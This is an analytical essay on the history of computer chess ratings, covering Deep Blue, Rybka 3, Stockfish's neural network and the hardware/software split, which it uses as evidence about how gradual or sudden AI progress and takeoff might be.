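The human range is equally wide in all four cases, so someone can expect AI to cross it in a few years without thinking it is narrow. It would be enough for the inputs to grow faster than they did in chess, or for each increase to improve performance more.

### What chess does to the narrow-range claim

Chess is strong evidence against the claim that, because human brains are alike, programs must pass quickly from poor to excellent human performance at a skill. Weak and strong chess players have similar brains, yet programs still took a long time to get from one level to the other. Anyone who expects faster progress at another skill needs a reason specific to that skill, such as a method that scales better than chess programs did.

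The chess record does not test Yudkowsky's original claim that human brains lie close together among possible designs, because ratings measure play, and a conventional engine has no brain design to compare with Carlsen's. It gives limited support to his claim that minds could go far beyond Einstein. Engines have passed Carlsen's record rating by about 700 points, and AI Impacts knows of no upper bound on chess performance, but that margin is so far only a third of the distance from beginner to champion.

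Chess also doesn't show where general intelligence would sit on any of these lines, or whether such a line makes sense. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on a single scale and warns against treating success at one kind of task as a sign of broad capacity. For example, an engine that beats Carlsen but can do nothing else has no obvious place on a scale that runs from a mouse to Einstein.

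Barnett's version of the narrow-range claim is the hardest to test with chess because it concerns how quickly people learn. By his figures, the Go champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, and AlphaGo needed a hundred million, 2,000 times as many, to reach his level. AlphaGo was therefore still a far slower learner than Lee when it played as well as he did. The chess programs whose ratings climbed from 800 to 2902 owed most of their skill to knowledge and methods that programmers put into them, so those ratings are almost no evidence of how fast AI will cross the human range in learning.

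## Did the ratings ever jump?

Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on average, but those gains could have come in sudden jumps between long flat periods. The argument for a gradual takeoff depends on the rise having been fairly even. AI Impacts searched the Swedish list for jumps between 1984 and 2018 and found none as large as ten years of earlier progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years.

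### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the project measures a jump. A researcher works out how much the rating had been rising each year, up to the last value before the suspected jump. The next step is to continue the rise at that pace and find the date when it would have reached the new value. The size of the jump is the time between the actual date and that later date. As a formula:

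size of jump = (new value − last value) / past gain per year − years since last value

The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, an average of 56.7 points a year. It then rose 303 points in one year, to 3238 at the end of 2008, when the leader was Deep Rybka 3, the multiprocessor version of a new Rybka. At the earlier average rate, the top rating would have reached 3238 in the spring of 2013, 4.3 years later than it did.

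AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what must be the same jump to 2007 and gives a different figure for it, "a bit over five years". That figure matches the 5.3 years of progress before subtracting the year that had passed anyway.

For the other years up to 2018, the same calculation gives at most 1.3 years, in 1999, when the top rating rose by 134 points. In most years the leader gained less than the trend predicted. The method cannot test 1985, when the top rating rose by 196 points, because a trend needs two earlier values and the list had only one.

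AI Impacts took the yearly ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them, and it warns on its summary page that the whole collection probably contains many minor errors. A 50-point error in the 2008 rating would change the size of the jump by about 0.9 years.

The jump had no lasting effect on the trend. At the end of 2012 the top rating was 3221, two points above what the old trend predicted. A year later it was 3241, only three points above Deep Rybka 3's rating five years earlier. When Grace reviewed the record in 2013, she therefore described progress as smooth since the 1960s except for the previous five years, which had one large jump and then almost no progress.

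### Rybka 3 and the new test machines

It is hard to tell what caused the 2008 jump, because the Swedish association introduced Rybka 3 and faster computers at the same time. From 2001 to 2007, every year-end leader ran on the same type of machine, with a single 1.2 GHz processor. After criticism for testing on outdated computers, the association switched to a machine with twice the processor speed, four cores instead of one and a 64-bit operating system.

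Grace separated the two causes by looking at CCRL and CEGT, two other rating lists whose testers had not changed their hardware. Both lists also showed a large jump when Rybka 3 arrived, so the program itself must have been much better. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when its hardware changed, which she attributed to the new machines. That leaves about 180 of the 303 points for Rybka 3, roughly the size of the jump she found on the other lists.

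Later figures for those lists show a smaller jump. *ELO progression measured by year*, on rebel13.nl, gives the best engine for each year as of October 2021. The top rating rose in 2008 by 87 to 106 points on CCRL and by 107 to 116 on CEGT, depending on the number of processors. If those figures are right, the new machines account for around 200 points of the Swedish jump. Grace used archived copies of the lists, and the testers may have recalculated their ratings since then.

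The Swedish association later ran a more direct test by putting Deep Rybka 3 on one of the old machines. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports the results:

| Program | Machine | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | Old | 2925 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | Old | 3066 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | New | 3227 |

The better program added 141 points and the better machine another 161, so each contributed about half. Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the old machine, so its rating there is uncertain by about 50 points either way. Gains by two other programs on the new machine support the hardware estimate, with Fritz 11 gaining 166 points and Shredder 11 gaining 130.

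At 56.7 points a year, Rybka 3's own 141 points would be a jump of only 1.5 years. But this comparison understates the program's advance, because the earlier trend also included gains from faster computers. Grace roughly estimates that these supplied about half of all progress. If better programs had been adding only 28 points a year, 141 points would be five years of progress, and the jump would be four years again. Rybka 3 was therefore a large advance in chess programming by past standards, even without counting the new hardware that arrived with it.

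The hardware half of the jump reflects when the testers changed machines more than how computers progressed. Processors had improved throughout the years when the association kept its old machines, but those improvements all showed up in its list at once in 2008. We can allow for this by measuring from the end of 2001, when the old machines first appeared at the top of the list. Until then, the top rating had risen by 63.4 points a year. It rose by another 529 points in the next seven years, which would have taken 8.3 years at the earlier pace, so Deep Rybka 3 reached its rating only 1.3 years early.

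### Changing the rating scale

Measuring jumps in years largely avoids the problem of which rating scale to use. If every rating were multiplied by 1.5, the 2008 jump would grow from 303 points to about 455, but the yearly gain would also grow, from 56.7 to 85, so the jump would still be 4.3 years. So even if the Swedish scale exaggerates the gaps between engines, the size of a jump in years stays the same as long as every gap is exaggerated by the same factor.

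The result stays the same on Felten's exponential scale if the trend is converted along with the ratings, because the converted trend still reaches Deep Rybka 3's value in the spring of 2013. Fitting a straight line to the converted ratings would instead make the same jump worth about 108 years. Under AI Impacts' rules, researchers avoid this mistake by treating a trend that curves upward as exponential.

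A change that affects only part of the record could still distort the result. The top rating rose by 13 points in 2000, the year the association reduced its ratings by 100 points. If the 1999 rating is from before the reduction, the real gain was 113 points, a jump of 0.8 years, so the reduction cannot have hidden a ten-year jump.

### How firm is the finding?

The size of the jump depends on which years one uses for the trend. AI Impacts draws a straight line from the first value to the last, and its researchers use their own judgment about where a trend starts. The 2008 jump changes as follows:

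| Start of trend | Points a year up to 2007 | Size of 2008 jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 56.7 | 4.3 years |
| 1985 | 50.4 | 5.0 years |
| 2001 | 37.7 | 7.0 years |
| 2006 | 33.0 | 8.2 years |

The last row gives the largest jump that any starting year can produce. The Swedish list therefore has no ten-year jump in 2008 whichever year the trend starts from, although the figure of four years does depend on that choice.

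Shorter records are much less reliable. On CEGT's single-processor list, the top rating rose by only 6 points in 2007 and then by 107 in 2008. By the formula alone, this is a jump of nearly 17 years. But one slow year is hardly a trend, and AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks with an established trend. This judgment greatly affects the project's results. *The search for discontinuities*, a blog post about the results, counts 15 events that caused robust jumps of at least ten years and another 48 whose jumps were as large but not robust.

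Ten years is also a very high threshold for chess. To make a ten-year jump in 2008, the leader would have had to gain 11 years' worth of progress in one year, or 624 points. It would have reached 3559, a rating that no engine on the Swedish list reached until 2020, and scored about 97 percent against the previous year's best engine. On the human scale, 624 points is 30 percent of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen's record. If a program rose in a single year from 2200, the level of a professional, to just over 2800, the level of a world champion, AI Impacts would not count it as a substantial jump.

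AI Impacts chose the threshold to compare progress across many technologies, from ships to explosives, and it is reasonable for that purpose. Someone worried about takeoff may care about much smaller jumps. If AI researchers had a year to prepare for the step from professional to champion, they would not be reassured that it was less than ten years of past progress.

Yearly ratings also don't show how suddenly each gain came. A rise of 303 points between two Decembers could have come at about 25 points a month or all at once. In 2008 it came nearly all at once, since Deep Rybka 3 was already at 3238 on the association's September 26 list. Using more frequent ratings would increase the jump by at most a year, because the formula would subtract less waiting time. But the difference between a steady gain and a sudden one matters to anyone asking whether a takeoff could be over in months.

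The Swedish list also leaves out special-purpose machines such as Deep Blue, so it can't show whether the strength of the world's best chess computer ever jumped.

### Stockfish's neural network

The biggest change in chess programming since AI Impacts' data ended came in August 2020, when Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, began to use a neural network to judge positions. Until then it had scored positions with rules that experts wrote by hand and tuned through testing. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on the scores the engine gave millions of positions after searching some way ahead. The network thus learned to estimate the result of such a search without performing it. It runs efficiently on ordinary processors, and Stockfish uses it inside the same kind of tree search as before.

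The developers' own tests showed a large improvement. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the first version with a network was at least 80 points stronger than the version without one. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* an estimated gain of 130 points over Stockfish 11, which corresponds to a score of about 68 percent. An independent test found a gain of 112 points. In *SPCC*, a forum thread about that test, one user guessed that ordinary development would have needed about three years to catch up.

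AI Impacts' formula gives a much smaller jump when one applies it to the rating lists for 2020:

| List | Points a year before 2020 | Gain in 2020 | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish list | 54 | 44 | −0.2 years |
| CCRL, one processor | 40 | 38 | about 0 |
| CCRL, four processors | 37 | 37 | about 0 |
| CEGT, one processor | 46 | 125 | 1.7 years |
| CEGT, four processors | 49 | 105 | 1.2 years |

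On the Swedish list and CCRL, 2020 was an ordinary year. Only CEGT shows a jump, and it is less than half the size of the 2008 jump. Even if the estimate of 130 points is right and the whole gain came at once, it equals a little over three years of progress at CCRL's pace.

The lists disagree partly because they use different formulas to turn results into ratings. rebel13.nl suggests that CCRL's formula gives draws too much weight, which would compress the ratings of top engines. Uniform compression would not affect a jump measured in years, but the compression looks uneven. CEGT's single-processor ratings rose about a third more than CCRL's between 2006 and 2021, but more than three times as much in 2020 alone.

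The choice of engine versions may explain some of the difference. At the end of 2019, CCRL's leader was a Stockfish version from that December, while CEGT's was still Stockfish 10, which had already led CCRL in 2018. CEGT's gain in 2020 therefore includes ordinary improvements that CCRL had recorded earlier.

The gain was also likely to be smaller on the Swedish list than in the developers' tests, because the list's games are much slower. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers' single-core tests gave each player one minute for the whole game plus 0.6 seconds a move, while the Swedish list allows three minutes a move. With that much time, the old version could probably find by searching much of what the network recognized at once. Strong engines also draw more of their games at that pace.

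The yearly series also includes only the top engine, but the network helped lower-ranked engines too. Komodo, a rival of Stockfish, adopted the same technique. In *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), the latest Komodo is rated more than 100 points above the best version without a network. By May 2023, an engine called Rebel had reached tenth place with its own network, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* puts it only five points behind Stockfish 12. An invention can therefore raise the ratings of many engines by 100 points or more while barely changing a graph of the highest rating.

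The network kept improving after its introduction. *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess that quotes Stockfish's documentation, reports that the old scoring method was about 250 points behind the network by August 2023, when the developers removed it. If the first network was about 80 points ahead, the lead grew by 170 points in three years, or about 57 a year. That is almost exactly the pace of the Swedish list before 2008, although the developers had less reason to improve the old method once they had a better one.

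The top rating on the Swedish list barely rose after 2020, although CEGT's single-processor leader gained 55 points in the first ten months of 2021. The best engines on the Swedish list are so close together that it may no longer be able to show a large improvement. Its flat result for 2020 is therefore much weaker evidence of smooth progress than its steady rise before 2008.

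## Why did Deep Blue's victory look sudden?

Deep Blue's victory looked sudden because most people judged chess machines by whether they could beat the world champion. The answer changed from no to yes on May 11, 1997, when Kasparov resigned the last game of his second match against Deep Blue. Chess machines had been getting stronger for decades, but Deep Blue was also years ahead of any program people could buy.

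The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, but Kasparov won three of the other five, drew two, and took the match 4–2. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, the score was level after four games, and Kasparov then won the last two easily because he had worked out the machine's weaknesses. Hsu, who designed the chips, put more chess knowledge into a new version of them for the rematch in New York. Between games, his team could also change how much weight the machine gave to different features of a position. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

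IBM had prepared in secret. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, notes that a smaller version of the machine toured the country playing exhibition games, but outsiders knew only two things about the new Deep Blue before it played. Kasparov seems to have been shaken by Deep Blue. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, he suggested that human players had helped the machine during the second game, which IBM denied.

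The rematch received enormous publicity. Hsu reports in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that it drew 78 million web hits and five to seven billion impressions (instances of coverage reaching someone). IBM's share price rose the day after the rematch.

### How a steady climb produces a sudden result

Suppose a machine gains 45 rating points a year while the champion's rating stays the same. It would go from 100 points below the champion to 100 points above in about four and a half years (200/45), and its expected score per game under the Elo formula would rise from 36 to 64 percent.

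If we ignore draws, the machine has to win at least four games to win a six-game match. With p as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning the match is:

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The three terms are the machine's chances of winning exactly four, five and six games. The 15 is the number of ways it can lose two of the six games, and the 6 is the number of ways it can lose one. If the machine is rated 100 points below the champion, the terms are 0.103, 0.023 and 0.002, which add up to about 13 percent. If it is rated 100 points above, they are 0.326, 0.232 and 0.069, which add up to about 63 percent.

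Draws make the change even larger because they reduce the role of luck. If half the games are drawn, as in the 1997 match, the machine's chance of winning the match rises from about 9 percent to 77 percent.

The table shows what would happen if the two played a match every year, again ignoring draws:

| Year | Machine's rating minus champion's | Chance of winning that year's match | Chance of having won at least one match |
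|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | −55 | 21% | 31% |
| 2 | −10 | 32% | 53% |
| 3 | +35 | 44% | 74% |
| 4 | +80 | 57% | 89% |

By the third match, the machine has probably beaten the champion once, although its rating is still ten points lower. Because it gets several attempts, its first victory can come before it is the better player. This is one reason AI Impacts does not end its 49-year count in 1997.

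The whole change happens within 200 rating points, about a tenth of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen's record. Machines had already passed nearly everyone else. The Los Angeles Times (November 1989) reported that an expert could have beaten any program ten years earlier, but that the best machines would now beat all except the hundred or so strongest players. Kasparov had just won both games of an exhibition match against Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, and the newspaper took the result as a vivid demonstration of how far researchers still had to go.

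Earlier milestones were also spread over many years. Hsu dates a computer's first win against a grandmaster to 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes per player. The first such win at normal tournament speed came 11 years later. Anyone following these results had two decades of warning, but the public cared much less about each of them than about the champion's defeat.

Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue were too short to show by themselves whether it improved suddenly or steadily. Deep Blue scored 33 percent in 1996, which corresponds to a rating about 120 points below his, and 58 percent in 1997, which corresponds to one about 60 points above. The apparent gain of 180 points in 15 months looks like a leap because it would take four years at 45 points a year. But a six-game match leaves an uncertainty of nearly 300 points, so the two results fit a gain of 50 or 60 points about as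 well as a gain of 180.

### Forecasts made beforehand

IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming* describes Deep Blue's 1997 victory as a shock to most people but not to those who had closely watched chess computers. The forecasts only partly support this. Some were close, but several people who knew the field well expected a much longer wait.

Many of the forecasts come from a book by David Levy, a Scottish chess master, and the computer scientist Monty Newborn. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an internet newsgroup thread, discussed its figures four years before Deep Blue won. In 1986, Levy had taken programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend to the level of the world champion, which gave 1994. Three years later, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the computer world championship in Edmonton gave their own estimates.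 The table compares these and other forecasts with the match of 1997:

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's extension of the rating trend | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu's estimate at Edmonton | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Median at Edmonton | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean at Edmonton, leaving out "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's estimate at Edmonton | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
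| Deep Thought's developers | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, chess programmer | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

Levy predicted far better by extrapolating the trend than by relying on his own judgment. He had some reason to be skeptical of optimists. Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025) reports that in 1968 the AI pioneer John McCarthy told him a program could beat him within ten years, and they bet $2,500 on it. Levy won the bet in 1978, and in 1984 he still beat Cray Blitz, a leading program, 4–0.

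Hyatt, the author of Cray Blitz, had estimated 2000 at Edmonton, but he moved his estimate back by a decade or more after struggling for a couple of years with isolated passed pawns, which have no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns to stop them from advancing. Such a pawn wins some games and is doomed in others, and Hyatt could usually tell the difference when his program could not. He concluded that deep search would never make up for missing knowledge against players like Kasparov. The difficulty was real, but Deep Blue won four years later. People who work on a problem every day see the obstacles in detail, while a rating trend reflects the progress made despite all the earlier ones.

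Other contributors to the thread thought that winning a match would be far harder than winning a game. Two of them correctly predicted that a machine would first beat the champion in a single game in 1996. One of the two didn't expect a match victory until 2020, and the other never expected one because he thought no champion would agree to play. Deep Blue won a match 15 months after its first win in a single game.

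The Deep Thought team based its forecast on speed. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reported that searching one step deeper had added about 200 rating points, and that each step multiplied the number of positions by about six. The team planned a machine a thousand times as fast, which could search nearly four steps deeper. They estimated that it would gain 800 points and play 500 points above Kasparov's record rating. Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses, which is how he won in 1996.

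Deep Blue arrived five years later than its team had hoped and searched an average of 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. Even at that speed, the team's own rule implied that it should be more than 300 rating points stronger than Kasparov. It performed about 60 points above him, so the rule was probably much too generous at that level. *Deep Blue (chess computer)* cites an estimate by Levy and Newborn of only 50 to 70 points for each extra step.

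Levy's method didn't require a theory of how computing speed improves play, and it was off by only three years in a forecast made 11 years ahead. But this was a single forecast, and it would have looked worse if Deep Blue had lost the 1997 match, which could easily have happened in six games.

### How far ahead of ordinary computers was Deep Blue?

One reason to see Deep Blue as a real leap is its hardware. It had 480 custom chess chips attached to a supercomputer with 30 processors. It also never appeared on the Swedish list. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the computer magazine BYTE, stressed that the project was never just another chess program. Even its first version, which students at Carnegie Mellon University began in 1985, had a custom chip.

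Hsu tested the new chips against two of the best commercial programs running on a fast PC. He first used a single chip, which a hardware fault had slowed to about the same search speed as the PC programs, and it won all ten games. After 30 more games, some played by a system of several chips, the chips had scored 95 percent. Hsu converted this into a lead of 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the formula. At the Swedish list's pace of 58 points a year, that is five to nine years of progress. The full Deep Blue was stronger than the systems in these tests.

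Hsu warned that this lead had "no bearing on the real playing strength", because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same serious weaknesses in the commercial programs. Games between machines can exaggerate differences in strength this way, so the date when ordinary computers reached Deep Blue's level may be a better guide to how large the lead was.

That date depends on how strong Deep Blue was. Hsu calculated a performance of about 2875 in the rematch but did not take it too seriously after only six games. Levy (1997) placed the machine among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. Moravec gave it a rating of just over 2700. The top of the Swedish list was at about 2709 at the end of 2001 and 2902 at the end of 2006. A straight line between those values gives these dates:

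| Deep Blue's assumed rating | Swedish list reaches it | Deep Blue's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 (Moravec) | late 2001 | 4½ years |
| 2815 (level with Kasparov) | 2004 | 7 years |
| 2875 (performance in the rematch) | 2006 | 9 years |

Later matches against champions suggest a similar range for Deep Blue's lead over commercial programs, about five to nine years. Commercial programs drew with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and with Kasparov in 2003, and one, Deep Fritz, beat Kramnik in 2006. Someone who followed only the programs on sale could reasonably have expected no computer to beat the champion until the early 2000s, and would have been wrong by several years.

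Some of this lead lasted because nobody else built a similar machine. In 1999, Hsu thought a newer manufacturing process could make a single chip more than ten times as fast. He was starting a company to sell such a chip and hoped a desktop computer with one could beat the world champion in a match as early as 2000, but none did that year. IBM had been willing to pay for hundreds of special chips, and by Hsu's account it could have bought a machine over a hundred times faster without improving the chips.

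Deep Blue had a long lead over ordinary computers but was close to the earlier trend for the best machines of any kind, which is the fairer comparison. Most of those machines ran on supercomputers or special hardware. Hsu and colleagues report that a program from Northwestern University passed 2000 in 1979, Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought had a rating of 2552 by the summer of 1990, a steady gain of about 50 points a year. At that pace, the best machine would have reached about 2890 in May 1997, when Deep Blue performed at about 2875.

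The earlier ratings come from the US Chess Federation, whose scale ran higher than the international one. The 1990 article lists Kasparov's record as about 2900, whereas his international rating was at an all-time high of 2820 in 1997. Adding 80 to 100 points to Deep Blue's rating to correct for this difference puts it one to two years ahead of the trend, far less than a leap of five to nine years. This estimate still depends on a six-game performance.

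Belle's rating also helps fill the gap in the record before the Swedish list began. It was about 2200 in 1983, close to the 2100 expected from a steady gain of 50 points a year from Moravec's starting point. The best machines therefore seem to have improved at a fairly even pace from the 1950s to Deep Blue, with the home computers several hundred points behind.

### Was the smooth measure chosen in hindsight?

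Yudkowsky doubts that we can infer much from smooth graphs about how people will experience progress. As Scott Alexander summarizes his view on Astral Codex Ten, progress can look gradual in hindsight, when people know which measure to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time by the measures they cared about. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, and when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. A graph drawn later would show the same rate of growth in both years.

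Yudkowsky raised a related suspicion about Go in his published conversation with Christiano and Cotra. Christiano had described the progress of Go programs in stones, a traditional unit of handicap, and Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched the past for a measure that made events look predictable. He also suggested that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industries that have them. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He added that the examples of gradual change weren't handpicked, since people had been looking at every case they could find.

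Levy extended chess programs' Elo trend to the champion's level 11 years before Deep Blue won, so the objection that the measure was chosen in hindsight does not apply to chess.

But a trend plotted in advance may not continue. In the same conversation, Christiano estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. People can also be surprised when a published trend does continue. Levy had plotted the chess trend himself and still guessed 2014, and the average guess at Edmonton was eight years too late. Yudkowsky's point about how people experience progress therefore holds even in chess, where the trend had already been graphed.

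Chess forecasters also knew the champion's rating, so they knew how far computers' ratings had to rise. But nobody knows what score on any existing test would mean that AI can take over AI research, so even a perfectly steady trend in test scores would not be enough to predict when that will happen.

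## How much of the climb came from faster hardware and how much from better programs?

The usual answer is about half each, but published estimates of hardware's share range from 30 to 88 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Some researchers estimated hardware's contribution from the historical record, in which hardware and programs improved together. Others ran old and new engines with controlled amounts of computing power.

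The split between hardware and software matters for takeoff because software can change much faster than hardware. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to start by improving its own code, since building new chip factories takes too long. If nearly all the progress in chess came from faster chips, and AI research works the same way, such an AI would soon have to wait for better chips. If much of the progress came from better programs, chess gives less reason to expect that delay.

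### Estimates from the historical record

Grace looked at six fields, including chess and Go, physics simulation and factoring large numbers. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of all progress. Her basic method was to estimate how much of the total improvement came from faster machines and attribute the rest to software. For chess she put hardware's share at about half, but she called the estimates "very noisy".

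A rough calculation supports her figure for chess. The engine Stockfish 8 can examine about 1,000 positions a second on a home PC from 1989 and about 71 million on a fast PC from 2021, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. That is 16 doublings in 32 years, or one every two years. At Grace's figure of 30 to 60 rating points per doubling, hardware would account for 15 to 30 points a year, or 30 to 60 percent of the usual 50 points a year.

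Grace also compared programs on equal hardware, where any difference in strength must come from the software. By 2013, the engine Komodo was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year. She warned against applying recent rates of software progress to earlier decades, because nearly all the gain since 2006 had come in one jump.

Estimates of hardware's effect based directly on the chess record can easily be too high. Levy and Newborn found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra step that faster hardware let them search. They took this as support for the rule that each extra step is worth 200 points. Grace pointed out that hardware would then account for all the progress of those 11 years and better programming for none, which she found implausible.

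Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) face the same difficulty with a much longer record in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They gathered ratings and search speeds for programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to a version of Komodo in 2019. Across 31 programs, a tenfold increase in positions searched per second went with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in speed explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings. They attribute the other 12 percent to other factors, such as better algorithms that don't depend on computing power.

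But anything that rose steadily between 1957 and 2019, including the date, would fit the ratings well. Programmers were improving their methods throughout, so fitting a line to ratings and speeds counts much of their work as a hardware gain. In the paper's own averages, search speed grew by 38 percent a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase accounts for about 34 points a year. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, which leaves less than 4 points for software. Komodo's lead over Rybka 1.1 on equal hardware implies that software contributed about ten times as much, at least over those seven years.

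Thompson and colleagues defend their reading by citing experiments in which engineers showed that more computing power improves performance. Those experiments don't establish that hardware supplied 88 percent of the gain. The paper's conclusion is more modest, and counts "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it" as part of computing power's contribution. In that case, the 88 percent covers hardware together with much of the software, and we can't use it to divide the credit between them.

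### Old and new programs with controlled computing power

A more direct test is to run an old engine on a modern computer. In July 2021, hippke, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, tried this with Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a current version of Stockfish. Their listed ratings were more than 1,100 points apart, a gap at which hippke expected Rebel to draw about one game in 2,200 and lose the rest. The faster computer should have narrowed the gap, but because Rebel lost every game, hippke could not measure by how much.

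He therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, one from 2013 and one from 2021. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that the older version, Stockfish 3, needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13. Good home processors had become about eight times as fast in those eight years, and the paper reports that giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power closed 189 points of the gap.

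The whole gap is 379 points on the CCRL rating list, where each version plays many different engines, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other. Dividing the 189 points attributed to computing power by each figure, hippke concluded that computing power explains 30 to 50 percent of progress and better algorithms the rest.

This probably gives hardware too much credit. Both gaps come from comparisons on equal hardware, so they measure only software gains, and the gain from faster processors must be added. If that gain was also 189 points, total progress was between 568 and 820 points, and hardware supplied 23 to 33 percent of it. Counting doublings gives a similar answer. Hardware's factor of eight is three doublings and software's factor of 32 is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38 percent.

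The experiment has other weaknesses. Three doublings closed 189 points, so the last two must have closed at least 190, even though each doubling normally adds less than the one before. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result. Stockfish 13 has a neural network trained on the engine's own searches, so part of its software advantage came from computing power the developers used beforehand.

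A rougher calculation by hippke shows how sensitive these splits are. He noted that Stockfish had gained about 700 points in eight years with constant computing power, and estimated that faster hardware would have added 375 points at 70 points per doubling. That gives software 65 percent, which he rounded to 70. But 375 points is only enough for a 40-fold increase in computing power, and he had written 400-fold:

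| Growth in computing power over eight years | Points from hardware at 70 per doubling | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (his later benchmark) | 210 | 77% |
| 40-fold (matches his 375 points) | 375 | 65% |
| 400-fold (the figure he wrote) | 605 | 54% |

Software supplies more than half in every row, although the 700 points come from games between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate its progress.

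### What a doubling of computing power is worth

The rule of 200 points a step came from Ken Thompson, who in the 1970s played versions of his program Belle against each other with only the search depth changed. Each extra step of depth added around 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Levy and Newborn estimated that one more step requires six times the speed, which works out to about 77 points per doubling of speed. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) calls the rise in engine ratings "strikingly linear" and offers Thompson's result as an intuitive explanation, since faster computers let programs search deeper and each extra step brought the same gain.

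The explanation is incomplete, because the gain shrinks. Belle gained less per step once its rating passed 2000, and Newborn found a similar slowdown in a later study. With Stockfish 8, the decline is very large. Each row below covers three doublings of computing power:

| Positions examined per move | Rating at start and end | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
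| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2716 to 3030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 21 |

The common rule of 70 points per doubling therefore holds only in the middle of the range. Grace's figure of 30 to 60 points per doubling came from Rybka, and the Swedish list's change of test machines in 2008 gives a similar one. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the change. If the move to a 64-bit system was worth 30 of them, as Grace estimated, the other 90 came from three doublings, one of processor speed and two of the number of cores, for an average of 30 points per doubling.

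Part of the decline may come from how developers tune their engines. Houdini 3, an engine from about 2013, still gained 70 points per doubling at up to about 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 dropped below that rate at around 1 million. Christiano asked whether such strongly diminishing returns are inherent to chess or arise because programmers tune their engines for smaller searches. Nobody in the discussion could answer, although hippke noted that developers mostly test their engines in very fast games.

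Ratings on the Swedish list rose at a nearly constant pace from 1984 to 2007, which a program that never changed could hardly have achieved through faster hardware alone. With hardware speed doubling every two years, Stockfish 8's gains would have fallen from about 135 points a year at the bottom of the table to about 10 at the top. Older programs would have gained different amounts from faster hardware, but unless their gains didn't shrink at all, programmers must have been making up for the decline.

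### Deep Blue and Rybka 3

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one, and that this is "definitely true in computer chess". The Stockfish experiment supports his claim over an eight-year gap, since the 2013 version was at least 190 points behind the 2021 version even with eight times the computing power.

He also compared Deep Blue, which he rated at about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, with Rybka 3, at 3,202 on 2.4 billion. If these figures are taken at face value, Rybka 3 was about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power.

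These units are not comparable. Deep Blue did most of its chess calculation on custom chips, whose work is left out of a count of ordinary arithmetic operations. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that Deep Blue's method of scoring positions was built into its hardware and combined about 8,000 features. An ordinary processor would need a long series of instructions to do the same. Rybka 3's figure appears to be the clock speed of the Swedish association's test machine, which ran at 2.4 GHz. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second on one core, but the machine had four cores, each able to do more than one operation per tick.

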